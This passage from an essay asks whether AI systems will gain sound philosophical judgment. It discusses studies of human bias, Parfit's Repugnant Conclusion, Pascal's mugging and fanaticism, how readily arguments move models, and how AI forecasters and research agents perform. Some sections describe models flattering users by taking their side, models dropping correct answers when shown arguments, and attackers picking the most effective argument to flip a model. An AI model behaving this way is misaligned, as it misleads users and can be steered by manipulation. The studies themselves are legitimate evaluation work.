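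One well-known experiment suggests that skill can even make matters worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. Such a table might show that 200 patients who used a skin cream got better and 100 got worse, while 80 who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 67% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 80% of those who didn't, but a hasty reader sees that 200 is more than 80 and concludes that the cream works.

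When the researchers presented their data as the results of a study of gun control, people became less accurate and their answers split along political lines. The split was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people protecting their standing in the groups they belong to. In their account, numerate people do the extra arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious reading of the table.

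Some later replications haven't reproduced the well-known finding that polarisation increases with numeracy. The more modest conclusion, that being good with numbers doesn't protect people from political bias, has held up better. That is still a problem for philosophy, because it means a person could be excellent at following arguments and still apply that skill mainly to the ones she wants to refute.

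Intelligence still helps philosophers, because people have to understand a difficult argument before they can judge it fairly. Someone who can't follow Newcomb's problem won't judge it well, however open-minded she is. But the research shows that an important part of good judgment doesn't come automatically with intelligence, at least in humans.

### Reflection and the study of philosophy

Psychologists often measure how reflective people are by asking questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long will 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes. Philosophers do unusually well on these questions.

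Nick Byrd, who studies reflective thinking, reported that philosophers still make some errors of this kind and that those who make them lean towards certain philosophical views. A third factor, such as temperament or where someone trained, could influence both how carefully people answer trick questions and what they believe, so this correlation doesn't show that the more reflective philosophers' views are more likely to be true. The trend towards one-boxing among more capable models is hard to interpret for much the same reason.

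Philosophers might do well on reasoning tests because philosophy taught them to reason, or because people who reason well choose philosophy. In a 2024 review, Prinzing and Vazquez found no good evidence for the first explanation. They had also found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general average on tests of reflection.

A year later, they had better data. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 American students, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. The records included test scores or questionnaire answers from the beginning and end of college, so the researchers could compare students who had started at a similar level. After this adjustment, philosophy majors still did better than other students on several measures:

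| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors' advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GRE Verbal, a test for graduate school applicants | 0.48 |
| LSAT, a law school test that is mostly about logic | 0.35 |
| Self-reported habits such as curiosity and rigour | 0.24 |
| Self-reported openness to other views | 0.21 |

An advantage of 0.48 standard deviations means the average philosophy major scored higher than about 68% of comparable students in other subjects. Philosophy ranked first among all majors on both tests in the table, but 30th out of 57 on the mathematical part of the GRE.

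This is reasonably good evidence that studying philosophy improves verbal and logical reasoning. The main weakness is that the starting scores for the two tests came from the SAT, which has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may already have been better at logic. The other two measures are self-reported, and a philosophy course may teach students to describe themselves as open-minded.

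The study gives less support to the view that AI will become good at philosophy by default. That view requires general training to improve performance in philosophy, but the study found that practice in philosophy improves performance on general tests. If anything, the results suggest that specific practice matters. The study also didn't measure whether philosophy majors had become better at philosophy. The philosophers in the experiments on order and wording had far more training than these students, and the wording of a question still changed their answers.

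Students whose verbal SAT score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy, but a higher mathematics score made no significant difference. Choosing a subject isn't the same as being good at it, so this is only weak evidence that people can be talented at mathematics but not philosophy, or the reverse.

### Why the link can look weak among professionals

People who doubt the link between intelligence and philosophical judgment often cite great scientists with strange beliefs. Isaac Newton, for example, spent years trying to work out dates from biblical prophecies. These stories show that a person can be brilliant at one thing and unreliable at another. They don't show how often this happens, because people retell them for being surprising and rarely tell stories about mediocre scientists with strange beliefs.

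A more systematic observer could also be misled by looking only at professionals. Suppose the correlation between general ability and philosophical skill is 0.5 in the whole population. (The figure is made up, because nobody has an accepted test of philosophical skill.) Universities select people for general ability, so academics differ from one another in ability much less than people in general do. If the standard deviation of ability among academics is only 40% of what it is in the population, the correlation among academics will be

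0.5 × 0.4 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.4²) = 0.2 / √0.79 ≈ 0.225

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one trait that goes along with variation in the other. General ability would account for 25% of the variation in philosophical skill in the whole population, but only about 5% among academics. So someone who spent her life in universities could easily conclude that intelligence has almost nothing to do with good philosophy.

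She would be wrong, because each extra point of ability brings the same average gain in philosophical skill in both groups. Academics differ by few points, so temperament, training and interests account for most of the differences in their philosophical skill. The link between the two abilities looks even weaker if universities also select for philosophical skill. A department that overlooks a candidate's weakness in one ability because of outstanding strength in the other may end up with members whose two abilities seem uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

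This matters for AI because a model may eventually be far more capable than any professor. If the gain per point stayed the same at much higher ability, such a model could be a very good philosopher, even though intelligence seems to matter little within a philosophy department. That assumption is very uncertain because nobody has tested people at those levels, and the gain could shrink or stop.

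Selection doesn't explain all of the discouraging results. Many of the studies of bias used university students, who also vary less in intelligence than the public does. Suppose their spread is 70% of the public's. A correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and fair-mindedness in the general population would still be about 0.37 among the students, and psychologists would easily have noticed it. They found almost no correlation, so the correlation in the general population is probably small as well.

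### From people to models

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, partly because the same things affect many abilities. A child with good health and good schools is likely to do better in both reading and arithmetic. We can therefore infer a lot about a person from one impressive achievement. For example, someone who can do research in mathematics can almost certainly count the fingers in a picture.

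Even if brilliant human mathematicians are usually decent philosophers, we can't infer the same about models, which don't share human biology or a normal education. The leading models of early 2025 could solve hard mathematical problems, yet those that Dai tested miscounted the fingers. Developers can also give a model millions of practice problems in one subject and hardly any in another.

Making a model larger and training it on more text tends to improve many of its abilities together, and the models with the best general scores also tend to do best on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. These patterns are better evidence about AI than any study of humans. But companies change many things at once from one model to the next, so if a company stopped working on everything except code, its models might stop improving at philosophy.

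Research on human bias also applies imperfectly to AI models. People may misread data about gun control to keep their standing among friends and allies, but a model has no such standing to protect, and no career built on defending a particular theory of free will. A model could therefore be fairer than an equally clever human.

However, a model can pick up a bias without having the motive behind it. Much of the political and philosophical writing it learns from is by people arguing for their own side, and a model that predicts such writing well has learned the patterns of one-sided argument. Preference training may also add a motive-like pressure that human philosophers feel less strongly. A model that scores better when it pleases users may learn to favour whichever side the user is on, so it could defend free will to one person and attack it to another.

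The biases of human experts could also distort the tests. One person rated nearly all of the critiques in LMCA, and the order in which she read them might have influenced her ratings, just as the order of trolley cases influenced philosophers' judgments. The other raters' independent judgments give some protection against this, and re-rating a sample of the critiques in a different order would give more.

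Developers can test whether order or wording changes a model's verdicts more directly than psychologists can with people. A philosopher who has read the footbridge case can't forget it, so experimenters have to compare groups of people, and they never learn which individuals would have changed their minds. Developers can give one copy of a model the switch case first and another copy the footbridge case first, and see whether the verdicts differ. They could do the same with the two descriptions of the disease programmes, or with "you" and "Jim".

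A model could run such checks on its own work by asking fresh copies of itself the same question in several forms and treating its answer as doubtful if the copies disagree. Human philosophers have no comparable method. But the checks would catch only errors that vary with order or wording, so a model with a consistent but false moral theory would pass them all.

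## Valid-seeming arguments that lead to extreme conclusions

Someone with a slightly false moral theory may do little harm as long as she never works out what it implies. If she gets better at inference but no better at judging premises, she will find more of its false consequences and may act on them. A commenter on *When to get off the train to crazy town*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes coming close to this. The commenter was almost a pure utilitarian and concluded that the best future was one where an AI filled the universe with tiny minds in constant bliss. Making this more likely seemed like the proper life goal, but the commenter kept putting it off and eventually noticed that the prospect seemed sad. The commenter now thinks utilitarianism approximates their values well in most situations, but not in that one.

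### What a valid argument establishes

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Someone who follows the logic perfectly still has to judge whether a strange conclusion is a discovery or a sign that a premise is false.

Uncertainty about premises also adds up. Suppose she is 95% confident in each of ten premises. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

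0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Both figures are minimums, because the conclusion might be true for some other reason.

She may also have missed a mistake in the reasoning. If there is a 10% chance of that, the 60% falls to 54%. A common mistake is equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through an argument. For example, nothing is better than lasting happiness, and a ham sandwich is better than nothing, so a ham sandwich is better than lasting happiness. The mistake is easy to see here, but "good" or "possible" can shift in meaning over twenty pages without readers noticing.

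The same arithmetic limits how easily she can dismiss the conclusion. If she remains 99% sure that it is false and accepts that the argument is valid, her doubts about the ten premises must add up to at least 99 percentage points. She could stay 95% confident in nine premises, but her confidence in the tenth would have to drop to 46% or less. Deciding which premise to doubt that much takes philosophical judgment, not just skill at logic.

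### The Repugnant Conclusion

Derek Parfit gave a famous example of such an argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose we can measure how well a person's life goes, with 100 for an excellent life and 0 for a life that is no better for the person than not existing. The argument compares three worlds:

| World | People | Wellbeing of each | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 |
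| A+ | the same 10 billion, and 10 billion more | 101 for the original people, 40 for the others | 1,410 |
| B | the same 20 billion as in A+ | 75 | 1,500 |

1. A+ is better than A. The original people are slightly better off, and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. B is better than A+. The same people exist, their average and total wellbeing are higher, and nobody has less than anybody else.
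3. If B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A.
4. The same reasoning applies to B, and to whatever world comes after it.

Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's wellbeing by a quarter. After 16 rounds, there are about 655 trillion people with a wellbeing of 100 × 0.75¹⁶, or about 1. Their lives are barely worth living, but the argument implies that their world is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. (In Parfit's own version, the original people gain nothing in A+, which shows only that A+ is no worse than A. The small gain makes the argument tighter.)

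Philosophers have tried to reject every step of the argument, but each attempt has an unwelcome implication. Some deny that adding people with poor but worthwhile lives improves a world. They might say that a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some critical level, such as 20. Adding 100 people at level 10 then makes the world worse by 100 × 10 = 1,000, while adding five people in torment, at level −100, makes it worse by only 5 × 120 = 600. On this view, it is therefore better to create the five tormented people than the 100 whose lives are worth living.

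Judging worlds by their average wellbeing also blocks the argument, but it implies that adding people in slightly milder agony improves a world where everyone is in agony.

Someone could instead hold that A+ is better than B, perhaps because B lacks the very best lives. She would then have to say that the 10 billion people at 40 should not rise to 75, because others would come down from 101. Or she could accept that A+ is better than A and B is better than A+, and still deny that B is better than A. But if she prefers A+ to A, B to A+ and A to B, she should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and could pay three times to end up where she started.

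Michael Huemer's *In defence of repugnance* (2008) recommends accepting the conclusion. Huemer argues that the opposition to it rests on a bare appeal to intuition, that several factors may distort this intuition, and that the rival theories have even more counterintuitive consequences. Intuitions about 655 trillion people are hard to trust, but the argument's premises also rest on intuitions, and its later rounds apply them to populations just as large. If we distrust our reactions to huge numbers, we should have some doubts about those rounds too.

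### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

A similar difficulty arises for the rule of maximising expected value. In the dialogue that Bostrom (2009) published as *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal maximises expected utility, and his utility has no upper limit, so 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the offer has an expected value of

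10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days

which is far more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over. Pascal could have named a lower probability, but the mugger could then have promised more days. To be safe from every such offer, Pascal's confidence would have to fall at least as fast as the promises grow, however large they get.

Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson describes a more realistic choice. A donor can give £1,500 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or to a project to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives could continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but success would be so valuable that donating to it has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, is better than a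 modest good that is certain.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of sensible trades leads to the same conclusion. For example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each new ticket has 9.99 times the expected value of the last. After about 693 trades, her chance of getting anything has fallen to half. After 50,000, her ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

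Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unpleasant features. Under reckless theories, she should have kept trading. Under timid theories, she should at some point refuse a tiny drop in probability, no matter how much larger the new reward is. Under the remaining theories, one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

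The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that extra happy years eventually add almost nothing. This makes choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose the value of a world is *N* / (*N* + 100), where *N* is how many billions of good lives it ever contains, and we can either add 10 billion good lives for certain or take a 38% chance of adding 30 billion. If there have been no good lives before now, the gains are

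certain option: 10/110 ≈ 0.091

gamble: 0.38 × 30/130 ≈ 0.088

so we should choose certainty. If there have already been 100 billion good lives, the gains are about 0.0238 and 0.0248, so we should gamble. We would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before we could decide. A limit is also hard to believe in for bad lives, because the trillionth year of torture seems as bad as the first.

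Another option is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But one of the devil's trades will then lower the probability of winning to just below the cut-off, and the new ticket will count as worthless even though the old one was almost as likely to fail.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers these costs and others, and concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible by comparison. Beckstead and Thomas are troubled more evenly by both sides, because reckless theories conflict with some very plausible principles and value any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty. They also show that if someone handles her uncertainty about ethics by maximising expected value across moral theories, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes her reckless too, because its enormous stakes outweigh everything else. An AI system that hedged between theories in this way could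 become a fanatic without believing that fanaticism was true.

*The train to crazy town* (Chappell, 2026) favours dividing resources between subagents that represent different credible moral views. A theory in which someone has 1% confidence might then get 1% of her money, no matter how high the stakes would be if it were true. This limits the damage an extreme theory can do, but someone still has to decide which views are credible enough to get a share, and whether two similar theories count as one view or two.

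### Reasons to refuse

The philosopher G. E. Moore is famous for turning sceptical arguments around. A sceptic might say that if you can't rule out that you are dreaming, you don't know that you have hands. You can't rule it out, so you don't know. Moore would answer that he does know he has hands, so one of the sceptic's premises must be false. Both arguments are valid, but Moore can reasonably reject the sceptic's conclusion without first finding the faulty premise, because most people are more certain that they have hands than they are of any philosophical principle about dreams and knowledge.

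The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a different case for refusing in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He once read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric books on ancient history, and they seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, whose theories sounded just as good and contradicted one another. He concluded that he was a poor judge of arguments in that field and should accept what professors of archaeology say.

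Bayes' rule supports this policy. Suppose a reader gives a strange theory a 1% chance of being true, and would hear a convincing argument for 90% of true theories of its kind and 60% of false ones. Hearing a convincing argument multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the theory's probability to only about 1.5%. If she is as easily convinced of false theories as of true ones, she should ignore the argument.

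An AI system may need this policy more than people do, because users can search for arguments that convince it. If each bad argument has a 1% chance of convincing a model, independently of the others, someone who tries 1,000 of them will almost certainly succeed. A model that searches through thousands of its own arguments for an exciting conclusion runs the same risk, and being cleverer helps it produce more arguments as well as judge each one.

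In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), the AI researcher compares philosophical arguments about doing good to a "train going to crazy town", an image that has become popular. Some people get off before reaching the conclusion that they should care only about the survival of humanity in the very long run. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this may be an express train. If the premises that justify the milder conclusions also imply the most extreme one, people need a reason for stopping where they do.

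### Reasons to follow the argument

People have also rejected good arguments because their conclusions sounded absurd. After Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, Thomas Taylor parodied it in *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which suggested that such reasoning would also give rights to animals. Taylor expected readers to find this ridiculous and reject the reasoning. He was making Moore's move, but he was wrong about women, and many people now think he was also wrong about animals.

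Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote a defence of decriminalising homosexuality around 1785 that he never dared to publish. He argued that homosexual acts gave pleasure to those who took part and harmed nobody else, so there was no good reason to punish them. Most of his contemporaries were surely more confident that the acts were wicked than that Bentham's principles were true.

We remember these cases because the arguments turned out to be good. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay describes a case in which convincing arguments supported a bad conclusion. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people whom the state considered unfit. The student had been researching the history of eugenics and found its supporters' arguments very convincing. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons. We can't tell whether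 he had a good argument, a religious objection or just a feeling that something was wrong, but his vote was better than those of his more brilliant colleagues.

Alexander grants that somebody has to take strange arguments seriously. People who do are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that something basic and widely accepted is wrong.

### Telling good resistance from prejudice

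Strength of feeling doesn't distinguish Butler from Taylor's readers. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that repugnance can express a wisdom that reason can't fully articulate, and that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss it. But *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett 2016) notes that Kass was writing about IVF as well as human cloning. Millions of families have now had children through IVF, and few people still find it repugnant.

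A better test is whether something other than the truth explains the reaction. A slave owner who finds abolition absurd has an obvious interest in thinking so, and disgust at unfamiliar sexual practices is a poor guide to whether they hurt anyone. By contrast, someone who refuses to let a surgeon kill one patient to save five gains nothing by refusing. But the test is rarely conclusive, because a determined critic can find an explanation that discredits almost any intuition, including the ones that support the argument's premises.

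It also helps to try the same reasoning on other cases. If an argument for giving all one's money to a brain simulation project would work equally well for giving it to Pascal's mugger, a donor has reason to distrust it even if she can't say which premise fails. Taylor tried to show that Wollstonecraft's argument proved too much, but the conclusion he thought went too far may have been correct. So this test, too, depends on already having some reliable judgments.

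Perhaps the most useful distinction is between believing an argument and acting on it. Chappell suggests separating ideal moral theory from practical guidance for imperfect people. A person could think the Repugnant Conclusion has a 40% chance of being true, keep studying it, and still refuse to make anyone miserable because of it. Wollstonecraft mainly asked people to stop excluding women, and society could test her ideas gradually, for example by educating more girls. The eugenicists wanted irreversible operations. A rule requiring more certainty before doing permanent harm would have stopped them and allowed most of what Wollstonecraft wanted. The rule is imperfect because refusing to act can also do permanent harm, but people can apply it without first finding the faulty premise.

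### How easily arguments sway models

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up correct answers. The researchers told each model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a general knowledge test that covers 57 subjects. In a new session, the model answered the same question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again.

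The seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest rate, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Among three Qwen models, the rate fell from 64.3% to 39.3% to 17.5% as size increased, but a large Llama model did much worse than a far smaller Qwen. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. When the researchers took arguments from several models and used the most effective one for each question, the rate rose by up to 23.6 points, which shows how much an attacker can gain by searching for the best argument.

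The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, and several of the models were small, so today's leading models would probably do better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on this test, but it would also have rejected Wollstonecraft's arguments, so being hard to persuade isn't the same as having good judgment. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) distinguishes justified changes of mind from unnecessary ones. When the researchers withdrew some of the support for an answer, models tended to change it even if the remaining support was enough to justify it.

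Moral questions are closer to philosophers' extreme arguments. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and asked them to place their answers on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed each model its earlier answer along with an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points away, models typically moved 30 to 50% of the distance towards it. When it was at least four points away, they moved only 7 to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended position in 157 trials at those distances. Newer models were open to a wider range of views than older ones, but more sharply resisted views outside that range.

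This doesn't seem to be because the arguments for distant positions were weaker. When Wang and Koch controlled for argument quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated effect of distance changed by only 3 to 19%, although Sonnet was one of the eight models tested. Resisting distant views gives models some protection against fanatics. But a model that resists views for being far from its own would resist the abolition of slavery if it had started out in favour of slavery. It might also be vulnerable to arguments like Parfit's, in which every step is short. Wang and Koch tested single arguments, so their results don't show whether a series of small steps could lead a model to a position it would have rejected if asked to accept it in one step.

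### Whether better reasoners go further

Little evidence so far suggests that models that reason more accept more extreme conclusions. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined a claim that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian. Both reasoning and ordinary models mostly gave the utilitarian answer when asked whether to divert a runaway trolley to save more people. The reasoning models were just more decisive and less affected by changes in wording. Diverting the trolley is also a popular choice among people, so it isn't an extreme conclusion.

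*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that models strongly endorsed caring about everyone's welfare impartially but strongly rejected harming some people to help others. This combination matched neither the general public's views nor any of the moral theories in the comparison. In Cotra's terms, the models get off the train before impartial concern requires harming anyone. They may have good judgment about where to stop, or developers may have trained them to avoid endorsing harm.

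The closest thing to a test of fanaticism is an experiment with the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about gambling. In the usual version, a fair coin lands until it comes up heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. Its expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, so someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), 26 of 28 models named a finite limit, and the median was $10. People usually offer small amounts as well. The researchers caution that models may simply have learned what a reasonable bid looks like. Refusing to bet a fortune is also sensible for anyone who values each extra dollar less than the last. A model could easily pass this test and still be a fanatic about lives.

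### Finding the weak premise

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models reject bad premises in mechanics. They wrote 30 valid problems and a version of each that a changed value or assumption made physically impossible. The initial prompts didn't warn the models that a problem might be impossible, and three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang later gave four models the option of calling a problem flawed and asked them to explain the defect. Three then rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

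Philosophical premises are harder to check. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model look for counterexamples to a definition while another copy repaired it, as philosophers did with the definition of knowledge after Gettier. Over thousands of rounds on 20 concepts, the definitions got longer but no more accurate, and a model acting as judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. A model that accepts too many counterexamples could abandon a true premise because of a bad objection. However, Cooper and colleagues found that stronger models are better at rating philosophical critiques.

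Models also have trouble judging an argument's logic separately from its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes a tendency, which people share, to judge an argument as more logical when its conclusion is believable. This tendency could protect a model from Pascal's mugger, but for a bad reason. The model would reject the argument as invalid instead of looking for the false premise. A model that had learned the opinions of 1785 would reject Bentham's case for decriminalising homosexuality in the same way.

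Direct tests of this kind of judgment are scarce. None of these studies gave models a valid argument for an extreme conclusion and recorded which premise they gave up. Researchers could run such a test with Parfit's argument by asking separate copies of a model how likely each premise is, then asking another copy how likely the conclusion is. If the conclusion's probability were too low to be consistent with those of the premises, the model would have rejected the conclusion without doubting the premises enough to justify doing so. Researchers could also lead one copy through all 16 rounds and ask another directly about the final world. To test for prejudice, they could use the same premise to support a welcome conclusion and an unwelcome one, and check whether the model doubts the premise only in the unwelcome case.

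## Other judgment-heavy work with slow or missing feedback

Forecasters, scientists, software engineers and novelists also have to rely on judgment when they have no answer key, though somebody can usually tell eventually how well their judgments turned out. If AI systems have gained good judgment in these fields as they became more capable, that is some reason to expect the same in philosophy. The strength of that reason depends on what these fields have that philosophy lacks.

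### When experience produces good judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions work. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that actually correlate with the outcome, and the person has had enough practice and good feedback to learn those cues.

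Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. The nurses could learn these cues because a sick baby soon shows obvious symptoms. A stock trader may have just as many years of experience, but if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

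Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to have uneven skills. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at noticing fraud.

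Only some parts of philosophy meet the two conditions. An argument that relies on a word with two meanings looks much the same whatever its subject, and a colleague can quickly point out the flaw. That would help explain why philosophers seem better at evaluating arguments than at judging cases consistently. Simplicity may be a valid cue that a moral theory is true, but nobody has been able to count how often simple theories turn out to be right, so nobody has had a chance to learn from the results.

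Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. A philosopher has a similar problem if she teaches her students to share an intuition and then counts their agreement as support for it.

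A thinker also can't rely on feeling sure. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, not on how good it is. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, which works by making beliefs more consistent. Someone who does it well will probably become more confident even if she started from the wrong judgments.

These conditions are about quick human intuitions, and philosophers mostly argue slowly. Models can also practise on far more cases than any nurse will see. But a million practice cases are of little use if nobody can say which answers were right, and on that point the fields differ a lot:

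| Field | What counts as success | How late the feedback comes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Probabilities that fit what happens | Usually weeks or months |
| Research taste | Choosing questions and experiments that lead somewhere | Months for reviews, years for influence |
| Software design | Code that others accept and can build on | Minutes for tests, days for review, years for the design |
| Creative writing | Work that good readers value | Days for a first reaction, decades for a reputation |
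| Philosophy | True answers, or at least better arguments | Days for an objection, possibly never for the answer |

### Forecasting

Forecasting has the clearest results. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's real chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, her expected score is

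q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and the other term is zero only if she assigns the event its true probability. Over enough questions, the score therefore rewards good judgment without anyone having to assess her reasoning.

Since 2024, the prediction site Metaculus has run tournaments comparing AI forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question under Metaculus's own scoring rule. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it has since fallen to 0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce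 a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

The bots didn't improve steadily. They had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three tournaments. Anyone extrapolating from those results would have concluded that better models weren't helping. People who infer from AI's weak philosophy so far that it will stay weak could be making the same mistake.

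The best individual human forecasters still have an edge. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines, with about 661 points to 621 for the best human. AI agents then held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

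A more disputed comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. *The copier line*, a critique of the test, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A model can therefore look like a superforecaster by staying close to other people's estimates. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint, though the firm sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer. The Metaculus result is less open to this objection because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

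All these contests use questions that resolve fairly soon. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of people who just read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein, discussing that study, concluded that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so experience can't help. Questions about which values a civilisation would regret adopting seem more like the ones Tetlock studied than like a question about Tesla's deliveries.

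### Research taste

Scientists use "taste" for the ability to pick a promising question, see which experiment would settle it and recognize when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The test used two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading machine learning conference but not yet published or put online, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. For each paper, the agent was given the research question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. It had to write its own paper, which the researchers who wrote the original then reviewed.

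One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems they met, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their opening hypotheses also resembled the human authors' own. But afterwards they dropped good ideas because of small, weak experiments. The agent working on chatbot personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a problem inside a model, and when they failed, it made what one reviewer called "a huge leap" and concluded that no such method would work.

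The agents could also ask AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later considered fatal. But it mixed these with many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

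This failure is close to one that matters in philosophy, where someone can list every objection to a theory and still not see which one refutes it. The experts who rate critiques for the Conceptual Reasoning Index score this separately, as centrality and strength. Kirgis and colleagues think that AI reviews might be good enough to train better researchers, which would be encouraging for Adelstein's ladder. But they also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

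Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one project with a different model and different software produced much the same problems. Stronger models have come out since.

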